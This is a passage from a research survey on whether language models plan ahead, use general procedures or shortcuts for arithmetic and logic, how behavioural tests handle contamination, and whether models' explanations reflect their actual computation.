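This may be compatible with the Qwen results despite the apparent contradiction, because the last few words of a line could be enough to beat chance. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually have a substantial effect only near the end of the second line. Hanna and Ameisen similarly found that Qwen-3 14B sometimes represents "night" shortly before writing "in the night". A model might therefore plan only the final phrase of a line.

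Maar and colleagues also changed the rhyme in every model by steering at the last word of the first line. This is weaker evidence of planning than it looks, because the same steering would change the rhyme in a model that improvised the next line and looked back at that word only when it reached the end.

The line break is a better place to intervene, and there the models differ. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, copied activations from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear", for example, into a run where it ended in "fright":

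| Model | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Up to 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | Near zero |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Near zero |

Patching the rhyme word itself worked in all three. The 63% is an average over only five pairs of prompts, with results from 40% to 90%. But Maar and colleagues independently found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

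Probes could decode the rhyme at the line break in all three models, so a researcher using only probes would have concluded that all three models planned there. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. Size alone evidently doesn't produce this mechanism, since Llama has more than twice as many parameters and doesn't use it.

### Planning in code

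*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) tests for planning in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. Gemma completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model apparently chose the rhyme only when it reached it.

They then examined 60 short Python tasks that the model had solved. They counted a feature as planning if it promoted a later token and suppressing it changed both the next token and something in between, and removed the later token altogether. By this test, the model planned on 13 tasks and improvised on 11. The other 36 received neither label.

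One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Just before the model wrote a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that would come eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and never specified what to sort by.

Another example raises doubts about the method. In the task of writing a function to find the nth tetrahedral number, the researchers trace the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. But "tetrahedral" comes after "find", and a model's activations at one word can't depend on later words, so the feature at "find" can't have been a plan for this formula. The researchers also report that some features passed both tests even though most of the words those features promoted were unrelated to the task. The figure of 13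 may therefore be too high, and the 36 unlabelled tasks may include planning that the method missed.

Without instruction tuning (further training on following instructions), Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. It still showed signs of planning when it failed. On the tetrahedral task, its features promoted both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus sign made the model produce the correct formula.

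### How far ahead models plan

A model outputs text one word at a time, but its choice of each word can depend on a representation of a later word. For example, the model represents "rabbit" at the line break, and later forward passes can access that representation through attention.

The distances in these experiments are short:

| Model | What the researchers changed | How far ahead the affected word was |
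|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | Features for "accountant" | The word after next |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Rabbit" features at the line break | Seven words |
| Gemma-3-27B | The rhyme at the line break | About 8 tokens on average |
| Gemma-2-2B | A feature for "1" in code | 8 tokens |

So the causal evidence covers roughly a line of verse or code. It doesn't show that models plan the end of a paragraph or the conclusion of an argument before they start writing it. How far ahead they plan probably depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about later output tokens a model's computation contained before it produced the first one. This information mostly concerned the next few tokens on text generated from formal grammar rules, but it extended much further on path-finding problems, where an early wrong turn can ruin the whole answer. These measurements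 are correlational, so they don't show that the models used the information to choose their first step.

Pretraining may put little pressure on models to plan further. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a model in pretraining always sees the correct previous words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the mistake doesn't make the next prediction harder. A model that learns from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning, has to continue from whatever it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen suggest such training puts more pressure on models to plan, but they didn't test this.

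## Are the procedures inside models general methods or collections of shortcuts?

A model can compute "Texas" as an intermediate step toward "Austin" and still get each result from a rule that works only for familiar cases. Addition is a good task for checking whether a model has a general method, because the right answers are known and a researcher can test every pair of numbers up to 99.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

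Lindsey and colleagues recorded how each feature responds to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then built an attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=". The graph has two main paths, which run in parallel:

| Stage | Size path | Last-digit path |
|---|---|---|
| Read a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combine the two | Near 36 plus near 60 | Ending in 6 plus ending in 9 |
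| Describe the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The size path gives an estimate of 92, and the other path gives a last digit of 5. Together they produce 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. Neither path carries a 1, which is the schoolbook method and the one the model's output describes when someone asks. The size path settles the tens digit, and any estimate between 90 and 100 would lead to the right answer.

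The middle step of the last-digit path amounts to one entry in a memorised addition table, but the same feature is active in many texts that aren't obviously about addition. In a table of astronomical observations, it is active where a measurement that began at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. In an academic reference list, it helps predict the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18.

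The model can also use a sum without outputting it. For "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", which the model completes with 27, the graph shows the features for 4 + 5 promoting the output "9". Other features register that a multiplication follows, and when they are active, the 4 + 5 features also feed a path that leads to 27. The evidence for this example is only the graph, whereas the journal example includes an intervention. It is still unknown how the model recognises that a reference list calls for addition.

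### Helices or heuristics

Two studies of smaller open models reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that models add using an algorithm similar to the one in the small network that learned addition with remainders. The study covered GPT-J, which got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, Pythia-6.9B (77.2%) and Llama 3.1 8B (98.0%).

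They propose that each model represents a number a by its size and by its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only one circle, this representation would be a helix, because the number moves along a line as it goes around the circle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way around and 59 is nine tenths, so their sum is one full turn plus five tenths, which gives the last digit, 5. On the circle with period 100, the sum is 95 hundredths of the way around. The numbers 95 and 195 are at the same point on all four circles, so only the linear part distinguishes them.

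To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers patched in the helix's approximation of the activation at the first number instead of the real activation. At the best layer, the real activation raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34, the helix raised it by 7.21, and a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit arbitrary data.

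In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, move both numbers' helices to the last token. MLP layers 14–18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't isolate the calculation the MLPs use to combine the two helices into one. They suspect it uses the trigonometric identities, and say this method may be one of several working together. The helix also explained less than the general-purpose summary when the task was to divide by 5 or multiply by 1.5.

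Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, describe the mechanism language models use for arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics". They studied individual neurons in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama 3 8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different features, such as an even first number. No single neuron has to compute the answer, because each adds a little to the score of 158 and together they give it the highest score.

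About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for Llama 3 8B to answer correctly. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons in the later layers to at least one simple rule of this kind. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. The researchers also chose neurons to remove for each problem, based only on the rules that should apply to it. Removing these neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules.

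Problems that Llama 3 8B got wrong had, on average, more relevant neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. The model therefore seems to fail because its rules sometimes don't activate when they should, or activate too weakly, rather than because it lacks a rule.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 follows a simple rule, but it also detects a position on the circle with period 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe how the model represents numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual neurons do with them. The helix account is weakest at the step where the neurons combine the two numbers, and a collection of rules could perform that step.

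The two studies disagree about how unified the process is. Kantamneni and Tegmark find an ordered procedure that first builds a representation of the sum and then reads it. Nikankin and colleagues think an unordered combination of rules explains most of the accuracy. The teams also concentrated on different models. The helix for the sum had less causal effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in GPT-J, so the balance between an ordered procedure and separate rules may differ between models. Both studies used numbers that fit in one token, and a model that reads each digit separately would need another method.

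### A board made of local rules

Othello-GPT shows that a general representation can come from very local rules. It is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of random legal moves, without being given the board. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's pieces, which then change colour.

Linear probes can still read the board from the model's activations almost perfectly if they label each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. When researchers edited this representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. So the model uses the same representation of the board to judge every possible move.

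Later work looked at how the model computes the state of the board. One rule in the early layers is roughly that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. This is sometimes false, and later layers correct the error. Some neurons detect arrangements of pieces that make one particular move legal. Removing such a neuron in the middle layers typically lowered the probability of its move by about 1.5 percentage points and hardly affected other moves. The researchers couldn't rule out a compact algorithm alongside these rules, but thought a collection of independent rules more likely.

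The architecture may force the model to estimate many squares at once from partial information. To work out which pieces change colour, a program would normally start from the finished board after the previous move. But the model finishes that board only in its later layers, and the early layers at the next move can't access it. With up to 60 moves and eight layers, the model can't update the board one move at a time.

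Models trained on other games can learn something closer to a general method. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that treats each square of the board like a token, internally represents good future moves. They also found that in some positions its current move depends on these representations.

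### Good predictions from an incoherent map

A model can also make accurate predictions while representing its domain poorly. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but they often treated two routes ending at the same intersection as if they allowed different continuations, when the continuations should have been the same. The researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' outputs and found that it included streets that don't exist. The models also often made errors when forced to take detours.

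In a 2025 follow-up, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best fitted its answers also differed between samples of solar systems. This is good evidence that the model hadn't organised its knowledge around Newtonian forces, but weaker evidence that its predictions came from a collection of shortcuts, because one can predict an orbit from earlier positions without calculating any force.

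Models trained on random routes had much more coherent maps than models trained on efficient routes, presumably because random routes show what happens after a wrong turn.

The order in which a model learns facts can also matter. Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, analysed a simplified transformer that learns that two animals both have feathers and that one of them is a bird. They proved that learning these facts together gives the two animals almost the same internal representation, so the model also classifies the other animal as a bird. If the model learns that one is a bird before it learns that both have feathers, it can fit every training fact and still fail to infer that the other is a bird. Results from experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters were broadly consistent with this. Such transfer is general, but it depends on resemblance and would spread a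 false conclusion just as easily.

### Logic problems

Logic is a stricter test because a valid rule applies whatever the statements are about. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The answer is "True", but it would be "False" if B were true. The problems covered 11 logical rules and needed one or two steps, and the models had to answer immediately.

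In all four models, replacing activations with averages had the largest effect in the early layers for the facts, the middle layers for the formula, and the late layers for the final question. This order stayed the same when the formula came before the facts, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the prompt.

The researchers also identified three groups of attention heads by what they attend to, and removed the most important heads in each. For Qwen3-14B with the facts first, the table shows how much the removals changed the difference between the probability of the right answer and that of the wrong one.

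| Heads removed | 8 heads | 64 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that look back at the truth values | −0.24 | −0.74 |
| Heads that gather information within a segment | −0.34 | −0.72 |
| Heads that mark boundaries between segments | −0.09 | −0.39 |
| Random heads outside these groups | +0.02 | +0.04 |

The groups were much less distinct in Llama 3.1 8B, and removing random heads also badly damaged Mistral 7B's performance. Both models solved only about 64–65% of the problems when the facts came first, compared with 87% for the two Qwen models. The analysis covers only problems that a model answered correctly both before and after one fact changed, so it can't show what happens when the models fail.

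Chen and colleagues found a general routine for locating facts and bringing them to the right place. They don't know what the MLP layers then compute. A model might apply "not" and "or" separately, or it might have memorised the result for each type of formula. With two variables there are only four combinations of truth values, so a memorised table could be complete. Formulas with more variables would better distinguish these possibilities, because each added variable doubles the number of combinations.

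### Learning what a word means in a puzzle

A model that relies on familiar associations should struggle when the words in a problem lose their usual meanings. Mystery Blocksworld tests this with block-stacking puzzles that keep the same rules but change the words, so "pick up" might become "attack" and "on top of" become "craves". *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reports that QwQ-32B, an open model trained to write long chains of thought, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the disguised ones, usually after 15,000–20,000 tokens.

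As QwQ wrote, its representation of "attack", which stood in for "pick up", became more similar to its representations of the words that replaced "pick up" in other versions of the puzzle. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. The researchers then added these later representations, taken from successful solutions, early in the model's work on new puzzles. In the best case, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%, though the average gain was smaller. From layer 20 onwards, representations averaged over many sets of substitute words helped more than those from a single set, and both helped more than random vectors.

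In the early layers, even random vectors helped, probably because they weakened the misleading ordinary meanings. Disrupting the adapted representations lowered performance by only 2.9 percentage points more than a comparable disruption with shuffled ones. The adaptation therefore helps solve the puzzles, but it explains a modest part of the model's success.

This adaptation also isn't limited to models trained to reason at length. When QwQ's base model read the same chains of thought, its representations adapted in much the same way. Training for long reasoning may mainly teach a model to write the text that makes the adaptation possible. Familiarity still matters, though. When the substitute words were random strings, QwQ recognised the puzzle as Blocksworld and translated it back, using only about 2,000 tokens.

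### One swap, sixteen questions

If different parts of a model share one representation of a concept, a single change to it should change the answers to many questions. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with four categories of concepts, namely countries, months, animals and number words. Each category has four questions, such as a country's capital or continent, and four concepts, which can replace one another in 12 ways. With 16 questions in total, that makes 192 trials. The researchers swapped the J-lens vectors of the two concepts in the same way for every question.

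In 76 trials (40%), the model's top answer changed to the one that fit the new concept. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials (53%). These successes are good evidence that the model uses the same representation to answer many questions.

Swaps failed more often when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Countries were the most strongly present and swapped most reliably, while number words were the weakest and swapped poorly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that the number swaps may have failed because the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or because it represents them there in directions that don't match the vectors for the words. If Sonnet 4.5 places numbers on circles as GPT-J does, a vector for the word "four" might well miss part of the representation. So a failed swap doesn't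 show that the model has a separate shortcut for each question, and 40% isn't an estimate of how much of its knowledge is general.

### Can many heuristics add up to reasoning?

One view is that a collection of rules is not a general method, because a person who understands why a method works can apply it to unfamiliar cases, while a collection of rules may fail on them. On this view, good results on familiar problems are a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. Llama 3 8B gets some sums wrong even though it has many relevant rules, and the taxi models gave good directions until a detour took them off the usual routes.

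The opposite answer is that every method looks like a set of simple rules when examined closely enough. An ordinary program that finds legal Othello moves also runs as a long series of local checks. If a parallel machine made all the checks at once, an observer might see only unrelated rules. Circuits that add numbers in a fixed number of steps also work this way, and none of their gates can add on its own. People memorise the sums of single digits, and nobody takes this as evidence that they can't do arithmetic. On this view, the rules would count as a method if a short description explained which rules there are and why they fit together. The helix partly provides such a description for GPT-J.

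The second answer, collections of shortcuts, seems closer to the truth under the working test used here, which requires an intermediate result that the model computes, represents, uses and reuses. Claude's feature for 6 + 9 passes even though it is a memorised fact. But passing is little evidence of how far a procedure extends, and the two paths for 36 + 59 differ greatly in how well they handle longer numbers. The first, a table of 100 digit pairs, gives the last digit of any sum, however long the numbers are. The second, the size estimate, always has to be within 5 of the true answer, which is a tolerance of about 5% for 95 but only 0.06% for 4,836 + 3,659 = 8,495. Unless other features determine the middle digits, the procedure that reliably adds two-digit numbers will fail on longer ones.

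## What can tests of behaviour alone establish?

A researcher can find out whether a model can add longer numbers by asking it to add some, without looking inside it. Behavioural tests also work on models whose weights are secret, including most of the strongest ones.

The main difficulty is that a model may have been trained on the test, a problem known as contamination. Web text contains many benchmark questions with their answers, and a model that has memorised an answer scores as well as one that works it out. Researchers therefore change details the model could have memorised, keep the method the task requires, and check whether accuracy holds. If it falls sharply even though the same method still works, the model was probably relying on something else.

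A model may do worse on an altered version of a task because the change made the task harder, even if the model never relied on memory. A model that does equally well may still be relying on memory, because it may have seen the altered version too. Most disputes over these tests are about whether the altered task was as hard as the original.

### Likely and unlikely answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, chose what to vary in their tests by considering what next-word prediction rewards. They predicted that models would do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even on tasks where probability should not matter. One such task is decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The decoding steps are the same for every message.

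One study took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Given enciphered versions, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the original sentences but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

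Bayes' rule shows why probability might matter here:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as text. With perfect decoding, only one candidate would fit, so its likelihood as text wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the decoding is slightly uncertain, so that "jungle" gets 0.9 for fit and "bridge" gets 0.1, but "bridge" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, so "bridge" scores higher even though it is the wrong word. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that models compute the two factors separately.

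GPT-4 had some ability to decode. A model that only guessed plausible English would have scored close to zero on the shuffled sentences, because nobody could guess a sentence like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" from its first few words.

These figures are now out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in writing. Earlier models had done much worse on rare versions of common tasks, but o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words (99.9%) almost as well as from the first letters (100%). It still did better when the answer was likely. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more tokens on unlikely ones.

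Models have improved so much since 2024 that o1-preview's error rates are a poor guide to those of models in 2026. The effect may also be harder to detect now, since a model that decodes every message correctly can't show a difference in accuracy. McCoy and colleagues had this problem with o1-preview, which sorted ordinary word lists about equally well in alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. When every word began with "i", which made sorting harder, it did substantially better in alphabetical order.

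### Familiar tasks under new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the rules of 11 tasks, including two-digit addition, which they set in bases other than 10. In base 9, each column carries at nine instead of ten, so 36 + 58 is 105 rather than 94. To check that GPT-4 had understood the instruction, they also asked it which number comes after a given one. The table shows its accuracy when prompted to think step by step.

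| Base | Next number | Addition, no examples | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that familiarity mattered. But the gain from worked examples is hard to explain as recall, because 16 examples can't contain the answers to 1,000 test sums. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in the same model.

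GPT-4's accuracy also dropped in chess when the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. It judged whether a four-move opening was legal with 87.8% accuracy under the normal rules, but only 53.6%, barely better than guessing, after the swap. It could still say where the swapped pieces started.

The mechanism described earlier for Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably give wrong answers in new bases. Its memorised table of last digits works for base-10 numbers of any length, but in base 9 the sum of 6 and 8 ends in 5, not 4. A procedure can therefore generalise across numbers without generalising across bases. Whether GPT-4 used such a table is unknown.

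A model can also fail an altered task because of a weakness unrelated to the ability being tested. Some researchers gave models analogies between strings of letters from a shuffled alphabet, and took the poor results as a sign that the models couldn't really reason by analogy. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes the failures to difficulty with counting, since a model has to work out each letter's position in the new order before it can identify the analogy.

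This kind of test is still useful for better models. As described earlier, QwQ-32B, released in 2025, solved far fewer block-stacking puzzles when the puzzles used substitute words.

### New numbers and irrelevant clauses

GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems, and its popularity makes contamination likely. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, turned 100 of its questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. In another version they added a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, including these four:

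| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. The researchers hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

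The drop from new names and numbers is weak evidence for this. If the 100 original questions are a random sample, a score of 87% has a margin of error of about 7 points, which is nearly as large as Gemma2-9b-it's drop. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR blog post, criticised the statistics in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study early on. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their test, but acknowledge that their results wouldn't be statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

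Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models using a statistical model that gives each question its own baseline difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 showed a significant change in accuracy. They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although the Apple team had tried to keep the ranges close. To measure this, they added up the logarithms of the numbers in each question:

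γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

For the kiwi problem, with 44 and 58, γ is 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.41, and multiplying both numbers by ten would raise it by 2. After accounting for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight cases. Five of the eight models also showed no significant change under any of four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a Python program instead of a calculation. Many of these models could still have a small real drop, because 100 questions are too few to reliably detect a difference of two or three points.

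The irrelevant clauses had much larger effects, which sampling error can't explain. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reran this test in March with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple hadn't released its clauses, so Opus wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that a reasonable reader might take into account, such as an alternative price from the previous month. On the 117 questions that remained, accuracy fell by only 0 to 2 points.

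GPT-4o was in the original study too, so better models can't be the whole explanation. Many of the errors apparently came from clauses that a reader could reasonably think were there for a purpose. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model, and it may have labelled a clause ambiguous because it was misled by the clause in the same way. This is less worrying because a second AI auditor kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%, and the drops were still indistinguishable from zero. Human judges would be a better check. The kiwi error is also hard to excuse as a reasonable reading, because a kiwi's size doesn't affect the count.

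### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Apple researchers reported a more dramatic failure in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They wanted tests they could make harder without changing the rules, so they used four kinds of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model has to move a stack of n disks to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks.

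The researchers compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without long written reasoning. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens and took 25 samples at each puzzle size. Written reasoning helped little or not at all on the smallest puzzles and helped on medium ones, but on large ones the accuracy of both versions fell to zero. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models an explicit algorithm didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities for planning.

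Critics found a clear mistake in the River Crossing results. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, yet the study scored every such attempt as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also notes the unsolvable instances. Scores on those instances provide no evidence about reasoning. Apple's researchers replied that performance had already collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle with an 11-move solution.

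The Tower of Hanoi has a different problem, which is the length of the answer. With 15 disks the solution has 32,767 moves, and 64,000 tokens leave fewer than two tokens for each. Even when the answer fits, small errors accumulate. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token has less than a 37% chance of producing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. The same calculation applies to moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and can't correct its errors, its chance of solving the puzzle is:

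| Disks | Moves | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The model is equally good at every move, even though the result looks like a collapse. A person who knew the method perfectly would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 4,095 moves.

But accumulated slips can't explain the failure on the 11-move crossing. To finish only 1% of such puzzles, a model would have to get about a third of its moves wrong. A constant error rate also doesn't explain why models put less effort into large puzzles, although a model might stop early because it detects that the full answer is too long to write.

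Reasoning models of early 2025 seem to have been unreliable at carrying out long procedures and to have failed at some short planning problems. The study doesn't show that they weren't reasoning on the puzzles they solved, or that later models have the same limits.

### Proofs that nobody had written

New mathematics avoids contamination almost entirely, because a model can't have memorised a proof that didn't exist. Anthropic reports that an unreleased Claude model found a new lower bound in work on the Riemann zeta function. Block's lookup machine could print such a result only if its programmers had already found it. Claude presumably combined techniques from its training data, much as mathematicians combine techniques they have learned.

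As described earlier, Shanahan is concerned that we can't trust a language model's arguments as we trust a theorem prover's without finding a suitable mechanism inside the model. When a model writes a proof, machine checking can partly answer this concern. The program Lean, for example, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. But Lean examines only the proof, so the check provides no information about how the model found it.

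Much of the work on the zeta function happened outside any single forward pass. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts and ran thousands of numerical checks. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

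A system like this can write down an intermediate result, test it with a program and return to it hours later, so its success is evidence about the model together with its notes and tools. The model has to contribute a lot, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different strings of 100 tokens, too many to search by blind guessing. But many moderately good ideas, carefully tested, might lead to the same theorem as a few excellent ones. Published successes also don't show how often similar attempts fail, which altered-task tests measure directly.

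### Errors that a mechanism predicts

A model's behaviour can be misleading about what it has computed. In the experiment described earlier, a statement of harmful intent reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku to near-chance accuracy on two-option questions, yet its "correct answer" feature usually stayed more active on the right option. A researcher who saw only the answers would probably have concluded that the model could no longer identify the right option.

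Behavioural tests can also check an account of a model's internals. Gao and colleagues found an averaging circuit in a sparse model and correctly predicted from it that the model would close long nested lists wrongly. If the model had closed those lists correctly, the account of the circuit would have been wrong or incomplete. Behavioural tests alone could have found the model's error, but only if someone had thought to try long nested lists.

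Researchers can sometimes predict a model's errors correctly without identifying a circuit. McCoy and colleagues predicted GPT-4's errors on unlikely sentences from its training objective, without examining its activations. Their account covers more tasks and models than the bracket circuit does, but it is less specific. When a model writes "bridge" instead of "jungle", it may have decoded the word correctly in its middle layers and then replaced it with a likelier one, or it may never have decoded it. Both would produce the same wrong answer, so to tell them apart, a researcher would have to look for a representation of "jungle" in the middle layers of a model that makes this error, then strengthen that representation and see whether the answer changes.

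## Do a model's own words show how it reached an answer?

Experiments on a model's activations are slow, and asking the model how it reached an answer is much easier. After Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave the sum of 36 and 59 as 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got that result. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

This explanation justifies the answer, since anyone who follows the steps can confirm that 95 is right, but it misdescribes how the model got there. The researchers built an attribution graph for the "95" in this conversation and found the same features as in the bare sum, some estimating the size of the total and others separately looking up its last digit. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process during training.

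*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces readers and gives a valid path to the answer, and faithful only if it reflects the process that caused the answer. Haiku's explanation was plausible but unfaithful, and it came too late to influence the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use what it has written. The chain may still leave out or misdescribe whatever led the model to write those steps.

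### What writing a step adds

Each token a model writes gives it another forward pass, which can build on the result of the last one. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. The task is to say whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones. The model alternately writes E and O, starting with E, until it has written one more letter than there are ones. For 1101, it writes E, O, E, O, and the last letter, O for odd, is the answer. At each step it only has to compare two counts and check which letter it wrote last.

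Without written steps, a transformer is limited to TC⁰, the class of problems described earlier. With enough steps, it can in theory simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but training may not find the parameters needed to do so. Kraus and colleagues therefore asked what a transformer can learn from short chains of steps and still do correctly in longer ones. They proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the problems it can learn this way are again limited to TC⁰. The proof assumes an idealised learning process, so it doesn't directly predict what a commercial model can do.

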